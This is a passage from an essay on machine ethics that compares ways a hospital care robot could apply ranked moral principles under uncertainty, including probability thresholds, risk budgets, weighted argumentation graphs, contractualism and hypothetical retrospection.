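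To handle the single-bullet case, Tarsney counts choices by what the agent can control independently. The marksman can decide separately whether each skier dies, so there are two choices even if one movement carries out both. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is one choice, with a risk of 15%, and the prohibition applies. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. On the ward, a robot that could answer either of two calls separately would be allowed to ignore both, while a robot that could only answer both or neither would have to answer.

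Tarsney thinks absolutists must accept something of this kind because of a chain of small steps. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, which makes at least one innocent death about 99.996% likely. If so, one person may take all thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing one button instead of a thousand, or by pressing that one button when the separate buttons are unavailable. It then seems permissible to press the button when it is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, and finally when one knows their names. The absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step to a single button that the agent cannot replace with separate ones.

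An engineer has less reason than a philosopher to accept this. The number of choices would depend on how the designer lists the options, and the hospital would be responsible for the total risk in any case.

### Where a threshold could come from

Even without accumulation, a threshold can look arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% risk of breaking a promise should be fine but a 28% risk strictly forbidden. His proposed answer is based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

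In Tarsney's example, someone can go to a football game, worth 20, or help a friend paint a house, worth 5, but may have promised to help. Keeping a promise counts as better than any finite value, and breaking one as worse than any. If the probability that they promised is p, painting has probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has probability 1 − p. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each of the other possible values, so it stochastically dominates the game exactly when p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 0.5.

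A threshold of 0.5 follows from a very weak principle of rationality, but it is too high for the ward. The robot would not have to answer unless an emergency was at least as likely as not. Tarsney himself finds 0.5 implausible for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and treats it as a minimum that other moral principles may make stricter.

Thresholds can also come from a limit on the value of lesser goods. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, start from the common view that saving an innocent life is better than averting any number of minor ailments, and ask how to compare those ailments with a risk to a life. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that an absolutist can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach describes one way to do this in *Morality, Uncertainty*, in which the value of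 additional minor benefits shrinks fast enough that their total never reaches a certain limit.

Suppose leaving an emergency unanswered loses 100 units of value, while the total value of the routine benefits of charging approaches 5 but never reaches it. When the robot knows there is an emergency, no amount of routine benefit can justify charging. If the chance of an emergency is 4%, the expected loss is 4, so a large enough routine benefit can justify charging. At 5% or above, the expected loss is at least 5, which no amount of routine benefit can outweigh. The threshold of 5/100 follows from these values, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate rule.

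This also avoids the inconsistency. Ignoring two 4% calls has an expected loss of 8, but the combined benefits are still worth less than 5. So whether the robot may ignore the second call depends on whether it has already benefited from ignoring the first, and step 7 of Jackson and Smith's argument does not apply. However, the robot may ignore only one such call, no matter how long it works.

Lee-Stronach asks why a benefit to one person should count for less because others have benefited too. Barrington (2022) proves that, given modest further assumptions, if we may ignore people whom a choice does not affect, then no good can outweigh every quantity of a lesser one. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on whether one does wrong in the process. This seems reasonable when someone tortures a child to make others happy, but it is much less clear why a water delivery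 on Friday should be worth less because the robot delivered water on Monday.

### Thresholds that vary with the stakes

Lee-Stronach also proves that if an absolute rule's verdict on an act depends only on that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, the rule cannot do all of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat a course of action the same way whether it is described as a whole or in parts. A second result replaces the last condition with the requirement that, in a forced choice between two otherwise equally good acts, only the less wrongful one is permissible.

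The ward example illustrates the second problem. The robot has enough energy to reach room A or room B but not both. An emergency has probability 0.2 in A and, independently, 0.6 in B. One principle permits only A if only A has an emergency, another permits only B if only B has one, and a third permits either if both do. These conditions have probabilities 0.08, 0.48 and 0.12. If the threshold is 0.05 and the principles rank equally, all three apply and no option is permissible, though the robot should plainly go to B.

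One repair is to let the threshold depend on the stakes, so that it falls when a mistake would be worse and rises when caution costs more. The moral losses from the nurse example give a formula. Let an emergency have probability p, and let medium and trivial tasks share the rest in the ratio 1 to 2, as in the running example. Charging has an expected loss of 100p, and answering has one of 10 × ⅔(1 − p). Answering is at least as good as charging when

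p ≥ (20/3) / (100 + 20/3) = 0.0625.

If leaving an emergency unanswered had a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.007.

The same method applies to the case with the nurse. When the nurse is nearby, paging has an expected loss of 5p + (1 − p), and the robot should answer in person only if p is at least 0.53. When the nurse is far away, the threshold remains 0.0625. At p = 0.1, the robot should therefore page a nearby nurse but answer in person if the nurse is far away. Both verdicts are right, and no fixed threshold for the rescue principle can give both.

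Stake-sensitive thresholds also remove the inconsistency in the accumulation problem. Each 4% call has an expected loss of 4 if the robot ignores it and 6.4 if the robot answers. Over twenty such calls on separate occasions, these losses add up to 80 and 128, so the robot may ignore all twenty calls as well as each one. The 56% risk remains, but avoiding it would mean stranding the robot for about thirteen trivial tasks.

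These thresholds are expected losses in another form, so the prohibition is no longer absolute. Huemer welcomes this and recommends giving every moral reason a finite weight, discounted by probability. Tarsney thinks this view "has lost much of its distinctively deontological character". Lazar is less worried. He argues in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have avoided decision theory because it looks like consequentialist reasoning, but that its central tenets should not put them off.

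The loss is practical for the robot, which would again have to leave a dying patient if it expected that staying would make it miss more than one later emergency. Baum and colleagues introduced constraints to prevent this behaviour. A designer could limit the damage by calculating fixed thresholds in advance for a few common situations and adding a separate rule against leaving a patient known to be dying. People could still read and check these rules, though they would fit unusual situations less well.

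### Risk budgets

The other repair keeps the threshold fixed but applies it to a whole course of action. The robot might be allowed a total risk of 5% per shift of ignoring any emergency. After ignoring a call with a 4% chance of being an emergency, it could accept only about one more percentage point of risk that shift. Probabilistic shields for learning agents use similar limits.

A budget removes the inconsistency because the robot may ignore either of two calls but not both. Huemer objects that budgets become absurdly strict over long periods. If a court convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the acceptable risk, the total risk of punishing an innocent person over millions of trials would still far exceed the acceptable risk, so the budget would prohibit the court altogether. Similarly, to ignore twenty equally risky calls within a 5% budget, the robot could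 accept a risk of only about 0.26% for each, so it would have to answer almost every call and would soon be stranded.

The order of events would also matter. If two patients called with the same chance of an emergency, the robot might ignore the first and answer the second only because of what it had already done. Huemer describes jurors who would need different levels of proof in the same trial because some had served on juries before. Tarsney similarly finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used up a lifetime "moral risk budget".

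A risk budget also needs a rule for which robots it covers and when it resets. If each robot has its own budget, a hospital can double the total permitted risk by buying a second robot. If the whole hospital shares one budget, a robot may have to answer a trivial call because another robot ignored a risky one. A budget can also leave a robot with no permissible action. If a robot has already ignored a call with a 4% risk, then receives two more such calls and has enough energy to answer only one, every option takes the total risk above 5%.

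A risk budget seems more useful to the hospital than to the robot. The staff can add up the risks the robot took in a month and, if the total is too high, install another charger or buy a second robot, so that fewer calls require a choice between helping a patient and saving the battery.

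## Weighing reasons by probability and rank

In their own solution, Baum and colleagues count every principle that might apply, in proportion to its importance and to the probability that it applies. The robot adds up the reasons for each option and chooses the option with the best total. Under a probability threshold, by contrast, a principle that just misses the required probability has no effect on the choice.

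They call the resulting structure an argumentation graph. Its nodes are arguments, and its links show which arguments support others. Support matters most in this graph, whereas many researchers on formal argumentation follow the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, whose frameworks record only which arguments attack each other. The robot stores the graph after each decision, so that people can later ask for its reasons. Speith revised the details in 2023 but kept the same three steps.

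### From possible worlds to a choice

The first step is a case distinction. For every possible world state ω and every principle ψ that applies in it, the robot forms an argument: if ω is the actual state, then ψ permits only the options in Perm_ψ(ω). In the running example there are two arguments:

- If the request is an emergency, the rescue principle permits only answering.
- If the request is trivial, the battery principle permits only charging.

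The medium task produces no argument, because no principle applies in ω_M. Low-ranking principles get arguments too, even in world states where the deontic filter would ignore them in favour of a higher-ranked one. (Both versions of the framework give the number of arguments as the product of the numbers of applicable principles in the possible states. It should be the sum, since for the robot the product is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.)

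The second step adds up the support for each option:

strength(φ) = Σ P(ω | θ) · relevance(ψ),

where the sum covers every pair of a possible world state ω and a principle ψ that applies in ω and permits φ there. The relevance of a principle is a number, or sometimes a list of numbers, that represents its rank. Equally ranked principles have equal relevance, and a higher-ranked principle never has less than a lower-ranked one. Speith finds it natural to multiply relevance by probability and to add the results, but leaves other methods, such as counting only the strongest reason, to future research.

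In the third step, the robot performs an option with the highest value of

force(strength(φ)) + EU(φ | θ),

where EU is the expected utility for the robot's ordinary goal. The function called force is there for a philosophical reason. The second step yields reasons to believe that an option is permissible, and these are not yet reasons to do it. Someone may have excellent grounds for believing that a holiday in the Alps is permissible and still have no reason to go there. Force supplies the missing motive, in effect a desire to act permissibly. If relevance is a single number, force can simply leave the strength unchanged.

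When the robot had full knowledge, it filtered its options first and then maximised utility. The new procedure combines the two steps, so that moral and instrumental reasons count at the same time. Baum and colleagues defend this with a case in which one option has very slightly more moral support than another but far less expected utility. A filter that kept only the option with the most moral support would discard the one with higher expected utility because of a negligible difference, which seems odd. They also think of reasons as forces that push an agent towards an option, and physicists combine forces by adding them.

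As an example, they compare an option with moral force 18 and expected utility 3 with an option that has 10 of each. Adding the two numbers favours the first option, by 21 to 20, while multiplying them would favour the second, by 100 to 54, because multiplication penalises an imbalance between them. They prefer addition because they see no reason for such a penalty, though they say they have not settled the matter.

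### The robot still charges

Speith gives a sample formula for relevance. If there are t classes of principles, each principle in the m-th highest class gets

relevance = 2(t − m + 1) / (t(t + 1)).

The robot has two classes, so the rescue principle gets 2/3 and the battery principle 1/3. The strengths are then

strength(Answer) = 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.067,

strength(Charge) = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

Charging has three times as much moral support as answering. It also has the higher expected utility, 0 against −6.4, so the robot charges.

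A trivial task is six times as probable as an emergency, so, leaving utility aside, answering wins only if the rescue principle has more than six times the relevance of the battery principle. The sample formula cannot produce a ratio that large for neighbouring classes. With t classes, the highest has only t/(t − 1) times the relevance of the next, which is 2 for two classes and about 1.11 for ten. Adding classes for minor principles therefore brings the top two closer in relevance.

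Irrelevant principles can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the hospital adds five classes of rules between rescue and battery, on matters such as greeting patients and closing doors, and none applies to this decision. Rescue then ranks first of seven classes and battery last, so their weights are 7/28 and 1/28. Answering scores 0.1 × 7/28 = 0.025 and charging about 0.021. Answering therefore now has more moral support than charging, although the patient's situation, the battery's state and the order of the two principles are unchanged.

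### Weights that allow trade-offs and weights that do not

The sample formula belongs to a family that Speith calls Archimedean. Relevance is Archimedean if enough fulfilments of a lower-ranked principle can always match one fulfilment of a higher-ranked one. This is sensible for routine work, where a robot might do better to deliver many low-priority medicines than one of medium priority. It is less attractive for higher-ranked principles. Suppose the agent who can only lie or commit murder has three lower-ranked principles that forbid the lie: those against lying, breaking promises and betraying a friend. With the sample weights, murder has a strength of 3 × 1/3 = 1 because it fulfils all three, while the lie has only 2/3. The deontic filter, which uses only the highest applicable class, would permit only the lie.

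To rule out such trades, the designer can use lexical weighting, in which each weight is a list of numbers. A principle in the highest class gets (1, 0), and one in the second class gets (0, 1). The robot compares the first entries of the totals and looks at the second entries only if the first are equal. Its totals are (0.1, 0) for answering and (0, 0.6) for charging, so answering ranks higher.

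It would also win if the chance of an emergency were one in a million. Speith at first says only that lexical weights stop lower-ranked principles from outweighing a higher-ranked one with "the same or a higher probability". The construction goes further, because any positive number in the first entry beats zero. Elsewhere Speith welcomes this as a form of the precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of disaster can be decisive. But a robot that could never fully rule out an emergency would answer every call until it was stranded. This problem led Huemer to reject absolute priorities.

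Speith calls the compromise neighbourhood aggregativity. The designer divides the classes into groups, allows trade-offs within a group and forbids them between groups. Resuscitation could be in a group of its own, above a group in which several minor duties can outweigh a medium one. Speith recommends such a scheme for the care robot and thinks the right grouping depends on the application. A nuclear power plant might need strict priority throughout, while a system that can do little damage might allow every trade-off.

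Lexical priority runs into trouble in the final step, however. Expected utility is a single number, so force has to turn each list into a single number before the robot can add the two. Speith suggests using the first entry that is not zero for every option. For the robot this is the first entry, which gives answering a force of 0.1 and charging a force of 0. Adding expected utility gives −6.3 for answering and 0 for charging, so the robot charges after all. The rescue principle has absolute priority over the battery principle, but none over the robot's ordinary goal, although constraints were meant to limit how the robot pursues that goal. (Speith's explanation in words differs from the formula. It describes force as the first non-zero entry in each option's own list, which would give charging 0.6 and destroy the priority over the battery principle as well.)

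### What a ranking leaves open

Rescue may rank above the battery, but the ranking doesn't specify how much more it matters. Decision analysts often face the same problem, because people find it easier to rank criteria than to give exact weights. The analysts use formulas that turn a ranking into "surrogate weights". *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) compares several of these formulas. Its rank sum formula is the same as Speith's sample formula. Rank reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and sum reciprocal weights combine the rank sum and rank reciprocal methods. Centroid weights are the average of the extreme sets of weights that fit the ranking. Geometric weights shrink by a constant factor s at each step down the ranking.

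| Formula | Relevance of rescue and battery | Strength of answering | Strength of charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum, rank reciprocal or sum reciprocal | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| Centroid | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Geometric, s = 0.2 | 5/6, 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Geometric, s = 0.1 | 10/11, 1/11 | 0.091 | 0.055 |

Every row is consistent with the ranking, but answering has more support only in the last. The result depends on whether s is 0.2 or 0.1, and nothing in the principle structure is a reason to prefer either value.

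Lakmayer and Danielson tested such formulas by simulating decision-makers with hidden "true" weights and counting how often the surrogate weights picked the same best alternative. For pure rankings, sum reciprocal weights gave the most robust results. Geometric weights with s = 0.2 matched the true choice in about 85 to 92% of runs with three criteria and three alternatives, depending on how the simulation generated the true weights. A designer of moral principles can't easily use this test, because it requires true weights, and philosophers disagree about whether moral principles have any.

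*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared the formulas with weights that people had actually given. Sum reciprocal weights came closest on average. Weights that shrink by a factor of 0.716 at each step did equally well on three of the four measures, and rank sum weights were generally next best. Speith's formula is therefore a reasonable guess about ordinary decisions. But a factor of 0.716 makes each criterion only about 1.4 times as important as the next, whereas the robot case requires a ratio above six. People presumably see a much larger difference in importance between a resuscitation and a flat battery than between, say, the price and comfort of a car.

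Lakmayer and Danielson also study methods in which people place each criterion on a scale, which shows how far apart the criteria are as well as their order. These methods performed better than rankings alone. If a hospital put rescue at the top of a ten-point scale and the battery at the bottom, the rank sum method for such scales would give them weights in the ratio 10 to 1, and answering would have more support. But someone then has to decide how far apart the two principles are, which is a moral judgement that the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

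### A common unit for morality and utility

Adding moral force to expected utility requires both to be in the same unit. Physicists measure all forces in newtons, but utilities usually have no natural unit. If a designer multiplies every utility by 1.2, a system that maximises expected utility behaves as before, but the interlocked procedure may choose differently. In the example from 2019, the utilities 3 and 10 become 3.6 and 12, so the totals become 21.6 and 22 and the second option now wins.

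Multiplication would avoid this, since rescaling all the utilities cannot change which product is larger. But it has a worse defect when utilities are negative. Answering has an expected utility of −6.4, so more moral support for answering would lower its score.

Speith claims that one advantage of the approach is that the moral and instrumental parts are separate modules, so engineers could learn the utilities from data and put a moral layer on top. The problem of units affects this advantage, because the scale of the utilities might change each time engineers retrained the system, and they would then have to reset the moral weights to match.

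There is a deeper difficulty, which becomes visible if one rearranges the sum. Let u(ω, φ) be the expected utility of option φ in world state ω, and let b(ω, φ) be the total relevance of the principles that apply in ω and permit φ. When relevance is a single number and force leaves it unchanged, the robot maximises

Σ_{ω ∈ Ω_θ} P(ω | θ) · [u(ω, φ) + b(ω, φ)].

This method is expected utility with a bonus for obeying each principle. In the original calculation, the reward for dealing with an emergency had to exceed 164 instead of 100 before the robot would answer. If we ignore the battery principle, the relevance of the rescue principle has to exceed 64, which is the difference between those two numbers. If the battery principle has relevance r, the relevance of the rescue principle has to exceed 64 + 6r.

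The solution Baum and colleagues propose amounts to an adjustment of utilities, which is surprising, because they introduced moral principles because they thought no such adjustment was enough. It improves on raising the value of a rescue, which did not help in the case of the dying patient, by adding the principle's relevance as a bonus only to the rescue at hand. When staying is worth v and leaving 1.6v, the robot stays if the rescue principle has a relevance above 0.6v. But its choice still depends on emergencies that have not happened. If it expected five later emergencies, each with probability 0.8, and could deal with all of them after charging, leaving would be worth 4v and the relevance would have to exceed 3v.

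With the sample weight of 2/3 and v = 100, staying scores about 100.7 and leaving scores 160, so the robot leaves a patient it knows is dying. Under the deontic filter, it would have stayed. Speith allows the robot to apply the filter first whenever it knows which principles apply, but then a robot certain of the emergency would stay, while one that was 99.9% certain would leave. A satisfactory extension of the filter should give the same verdict as the filter under full knowledge, and that verdict should probably not change between 99.9% and full certainty.

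### Overlapping and missing arguments

Because the second step adds reasons, it matters how the designer divides up the principles. Splitting the rescue principle into three narrower ones does not change the strength of answering as long as only one can apply at a time, since their probabilities add up to the original 0.1. If a threshold were used instead, the same split could leave each principle below it.

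Overlapping principles are more troublesome. Suppose the highest class contains four principles: resuscitate patients in cardiac arrest, protect life, respond to emergencies, and never abandon a patient in danger. If all four apply in ω_E, the support for answering rises from 0.067 to 0.267, and answering beats charging on moral grounds, even though the four principles may express a single concern. The deontic filter avoids this problem because it intersects the permitted sets, and intersecting {Answer} with itself changes nothing. Speith requires only that two reasons support a conclusion at least as strongly as one, and leaves open how much stronger the support should be.

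World states in which no principle applies contribute no arguments. This does not affect the comparison between answering and charging in the running example, because counting ω_M in favour of everything it permits would add the same amount to both. It matters when an option has no supporting argument. Suppose an emergency has probability 0.001 and a medium task 0.999. Charging is then almost certainly permissible, but no argument supports it, because the only principle that might apply permits only answering.

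In Baum and colleagues' version, the robot may choose only among options that at least one argument supports, so it would have to answer, however much utility it lost. If it then learned of a one-in-a-million chance that the task was trivial, an argument would support charging, and the robot would charge. If the task were certainly medium, it would have no options to choose from. Speith's final argument removes the restriction and considers every option. The accompanying algorithm still considers only supported options, so a designer should follow the argument instead.

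The graph also fails the test with the nurse. No principle that applies in any possible world state permits paging, so paging has a moral strength of 0 whether the nurse is next door or far away. Relevance measures how important a principle is, not how serious a particular violation is. Expected utility might separate the two cases if it happens to include the patient's chances, but then the moral distinction would come from the utility function and not from the principles.

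Finally, the procedure returns an option to perform, whereas a deontic filter returns a set of permissible options. A nurse can therefore learn from the procedure that an alternative scored lower, but not whether the robot was also permitted to choose it. One could call an option permissible if its strength was the highest or reached some cut-off. Speith rejects both definitions because a tiny difference in support would then decide what is permissible. The procedure therefore does not settle which options are permissible in a knowledge state.

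### Justified but not guaranteed

Baum and colleagues concede that the interlocked procedure makes strong guarantees "rather impossible". Nobody can verify that the care robot will try to save a life whenever there is the slightest hope, because a less important principle may outweigh the rescue if it applies in a more probable case. This is a serious concession, because they gave the need for guarantees in advance as a reason for having constraints.

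They argue that the behaviour will still be justifiable. The robot always performs an option that some applicable principle permits in some possible world state, and maximises the combined moral and instrumental reasons. It therefore acts on the best reasons available to it and can explain those reasons.

The requirement that some principle permits the option is very weak, since both answering and charging meet it in the running example. Requiring the option to maximise the sum is more restrictive, but the value of this requirement depends on the weights. If a robot leaves a patient because 0.2 is greater than 0.067, the comparison explains its choice, but the patient's family could reasonably ask why those numbers were chosen.

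The graph makes it easier to question the robot's decisions. The robot's explanation refers to the calculation that produced the decision, whereas many methods for explaining machine learning systems construct an account afterwards. Staff can also change what the robot knew and rerun the procedure to see whether it would have acted differently. Speith admits that the full graph would overwhelm most people and that someone still has to find a way to translate it into simple explanations.

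The concession may also go too far, because engineers can often calculate when a principle will prevail if the list of principles is fixed and the utilities are bounded. Suppose the rescue principle has relevance 1,000 and the battery principle 500, and medium and trivial tasks remain in the ratio 1 to 2. If the probability of an emergency is p, answering scores 1,000p + 80p − 16(1 − p), and charging scores 500 × ⅔(1 − p). The robot then answers whenever p is above about 0.24. Engineers could verify and publish this threshold, although it is much weaker than a promise to respond to even the slightest chance of an emergency.

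Speith mentions that designers can restore an absolute prohibition by giving undesirable options a force of minus infinity, but this sacrifices liveness. If charging were undesirable because of ω_E and answering because of ω_T, the robot would have no acceptable option, just as under the intersection rule. Applying infinite penalties only to violations of the rescue principle would leave the robot an acceptable option in the running example, but it would have to answer no matter how improbable the emergency was.

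The approach is also slow because the robot has to go through every possible world state. The algorithm saves some work by adding up the strengths as it goes, and the robot can reconstruct the graph afterwards if someone wants an explanation.

### Argumentation without a sum

Some later argumentation systems avoid some of these weights. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) weight facts rather than weighting moral principles in advance. In their example, a patient refuses medicine that a care robot has brought. The risk of physical harm has weight 0.7 and the patient's refusal has weight 0.9. The system finds two consistent solutions, one that respects the patient's autonomy and one that promotes the patient's health. A third solution accepts both principles but has an inconsistency of 0.7. The system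 weakly recommends not giving the medicine, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, and a human operator can overrule it.

Their weights come from fuzzy logic and represent degrees, such as how severe a condition is, rather than probabilities. If the weights were probabilities, the system in the running example would presumably recommend charging, since 0.6 is greater than 0.1 and the principles themselves have no weights. Comparing a risk of harm with the strength of a refusal also requires a common scale. Leaving the decision to a person makes this less dangerous, but a nurse with time to review each case could often answer the call instead.

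Other systems rank reasons without using numbers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds on the philosopher John Horty's default logic, in which the ranking can be fixed or depend on further reasons. A ranking that depends on further reasons would suit a hospital where the battery matters more at night, when the robot is the only helper on the ward. Speith leaves such context-dependent rankings as an open problem.

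The most direct contrast is *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), which starts from Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each affected person can object only on their own behalf, and objections from different people do not add up, so the strongest single reason outweighs any number of weaker ones.

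In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another member of the household, perhaps a partner. The smoker's interest in privacy has weight 3, and the other person's interest in making informed choices has weight 2. A reason must have a weight of at least 2 to enter the argument, and both do. The assistant keeps the secret because 3 is greater than 2.

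This avoids double counting, because four versions of the same objection are no stronger than one. It also prevents many small inconveniences from outweighing a life. But the number of people affected makes no difference, even when lives are at stake on both sides. Suppose the robot can reach either a room with one dying patient or a room with two, and all three have equally strong claims. Equally strong opposing arguments defeat each other, so the framework doesn't determine which room the robot should go to.

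The framework does not handle uncertainty about the facts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating facts as axioms, which nobody can challenge within the argument, so that the framework deals only with moral disagreement. In their example, the assistant knows who smoked and that this person has not agreed to disclosure. For the hospital robot, a designer would have to enter either "this is an emergency" or "this is not an emergency" as an axiom. The framework could then give a verdict for each possible world state, but it would still need a lifting rule to combine these verdicts.

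One could multiply the weight of each person's objection by the probability that it is justified. If a dying patient's claim has weight 100 and the claim of a patient who might later need a charged robot has weight 8, a 10% chance that the caller is dying gives the caller a claim of 10, and the robot answers the call. At 7%, the caller's claim would be 7, and the robot would charge instead. This treats risk as something each person bears separately, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggested for thresholds. If two callers each had a 7% chance of an emergency, the robot would still charge, because the framework does not add their claims.

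Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their framework judges one action at a time, so it misses harm that accumulates over a series of decisions. They also warn that people could exaggerate the weights of their own reasons to win, as patients on the ward might if they could declare their own priority.

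## Rules that need no exact probabilities

Fixed thresholds and weighted reasons both require a definite probability for each task, and Baum and colleagues assume the robot has these probabilities. But a robot on a newly opened ward might know only that emergencies happen, or that they make up between 2% and 20% of calls.

### Looking back from each possible future

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that an agent facing uncertainty should use a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. The agent imagines each way things might turn out and asks whether it could then defend its choice. It judges the choice by what it knew when it chose, so bad luck alone does not count against the choice.

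In one of Hansson's examples, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and gets nothing can still defend the toss because it gave an even chance of something far better than an apple. A person who takes the apple has no such defence for passing up the holiday. Tossing the coin is therefore the better choice, and we can conclude this without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

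Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into a program. For each action a, the program receives a set m(a) of branches, which are the sequences of events that might follow. An action is permissible if all its branches are acceptable. If no action meets this standard, the permissible actions are those with the highest value of

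Σ P(b), summed over the acceptable branches b ∈ m(a).

The program presumes that a branch is acceptable until a branch of some other action defeats it. Branch b₁ of action a₁ defeats branch b₂ of action a₂ if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did b₂ violate a moral principle that b₁ did not?
2. Was a₂ more likely than a₁ to violate that principle?

The second question lets an agent reply that things turned out badly but the alternative was riskier. For a utilitarian theory, the program checks whether b₁ has higher utility than b₂ and whether a₁ has at least as high an expected utility as a₂.

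The main test case is a university library system that could recommend a book to a student the night before a test. The system's only evidence that the book is useful is that all the other students borrowed it, and they might object if they found out that the system had used this information. If the system recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6, and the others find out with probability 0.05. The student passes with probability 0.7 after using the book and 0.3 otherwise, so recommending it raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of moral considerations.

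| What counts morally | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out matters immeasurably more than passing | 5% risk | No risk | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and the law forbids this use of the data | Breaks the law | Keeps the law | Ignore |

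The first three rows show expected utilities. In the last row, the law counts against every branch of recommending, and the student's interest in passing counts against the branch in which the system ignores the book and the student fails. Neither action is acceptable throughout. Ignoring the book wins by 0.3 to 0, because 0.3 is the probability that the student passes anyway. (The printed algorithm lets opposing objections cancel out, which would give ignoring a score of 1, but the choice is the same.)

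### The same procedure on the ward

For the hospital robot, the result depends on the moral theory. Suppose the program is utilitarian and treats the moral losses from the nurse example as negative utilities. If the robot can only answer or charge, answering has an expected utility of −6 and charging has one of −10. The program rejects the branch in which the robot charges during an emergency and accepts all the others, so only answering is permissible. If the robot can also page a nurse, the program chooses paging when the nurse is near and answering when the nurse is far away.

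These verdicts take the stakes into account only because the procedure now amounts to maximizing expected utility. If one option has the highest expected utility, no branch of another option can defeat any of its branches. Every other option has a lower average, so at least one of its branches must be worse than some branch of the best option, and the best option defeats that branch. The program therefore needs all the numbers that an ordinary calculation of expected utility needs. It adds a form of explanation that resembles how people argue about a decision afterwards.

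The program could instead use two principles, one against leaving an emergency unanswered and the other against stranding the robot for a trivial task. If the call was an emergency, charging cannot be defended by saying that answering was more likely to leave an emergency unanswered. If the task was trivial, answering cannot be defended by saying that charging was more likely to strand the robot. Neither option is acceptable in every branch, so the program adds up probabilities. Answering gets 0.4 and charging gets 0.9, so the robot charges.

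These totals are the same as when "acceptable" means "permissible in that world state", so Kolker and colleagues' procedure does not avoid the problem here. Its questions compare the options' chances of violating the same principle, but none of them covers whether violating one principle would be worse than violating another. Adding the utilitarian theory to the two principles does not help either, because the same two branches fail and the totals remain 0.4 and 0.9.

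A single principle, "do only what is permissible", would make matters worse. Charging violates it with probability 0.1 and answering with probability 0.6, so a robot that charged during an emergency could reply that answering was more likely to be wrong. Charging would then count as acceptable in every branch.

Hansson himself proposes a different rule for dilemmas, where every option can be criticised from some possible future. The agent should choose the option whose most serious violation, judged from any of these futures, is the least serious. This rule favours answering as long as the robot counts an unanswered emergency as worse than a stranded robot. Hansson intends the judgement of seriousness to reflect what the agent knew about probabilities, but the agent does not have to multiply anything by a numerical probability.

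*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) later extends the procedure from single actions to plans, and tests it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner minimises "non-acceptability" and allows designers to rank moral theories. A hospital could presumably treat rescue as a separate theory and rank it above all others. The robot would then answer, but it would do so no matter how unlikely an emergency was, as it would with lexical weights.

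### The worst case

If we measure the seriousness of a violation by its moral loss and ignore probabilities, Hansson's rule for dilemmas becomes a worst-case rule, which selects the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. The greatest possible loss is 10 for answering, 100 for charging, 5 for paging a nearby nurse and 95 for paging a distant one. The robot therefore pages the nurse if the nurse is near and otherwise answers the call, which is the right choice in both cases.

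The rule doesn't need exact losses either, because only their order matters. The designer has to judge that an unanswered emergency is worse than a robot stranded for a trivial task, and that a stranded robot is worse than a short delay in an emergency. This requires comparing losses in different world states, but it is much easier than putting a number on every loss.

The obvious drawback is that the verdict stays the same even if the chance of an emergency is one in a million. The verdict also depends on which possibilities the designer lists. Suppose the designer includes the possibility that a stranded robot could block an escape route during a fire, with a loss of 500. If the robot can only answer or charge, answering now has the greater possible loss, so the robot charges because of an event that will almost certainly never happen.

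Hansson's *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* proposes five steps for assessing arguments that rest on the mere possibility of a bad outcome. The first is to look for possibilities that point in different directions. For example, a charging robot might also start a fire. The second is scientific evaluation, which may refute some of the arguments or make them more specific, and the third applies two tests of symmetry. The fourth is to judge how serious the remaining arguments are, giving more weight to effects that would be new, unlimited in space or time, or liable to disturb a complex system. The fifth is hypothetical retrospection. An argument that a robot might block a corridor would probably fail the fourth step, but an emergency behind a patient's call is an ordinary event that nobody would dismiss as a mere possibility.

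The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), gives conditions under which it is reasonable to prepare for the worst. Most of them come from John Rawls's discussion of choosing the best worst case:

- The agent has no reliable probabilities.
- The agent cares little about what it could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The alternatives have outcomes that the agent can hardly accept.
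- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

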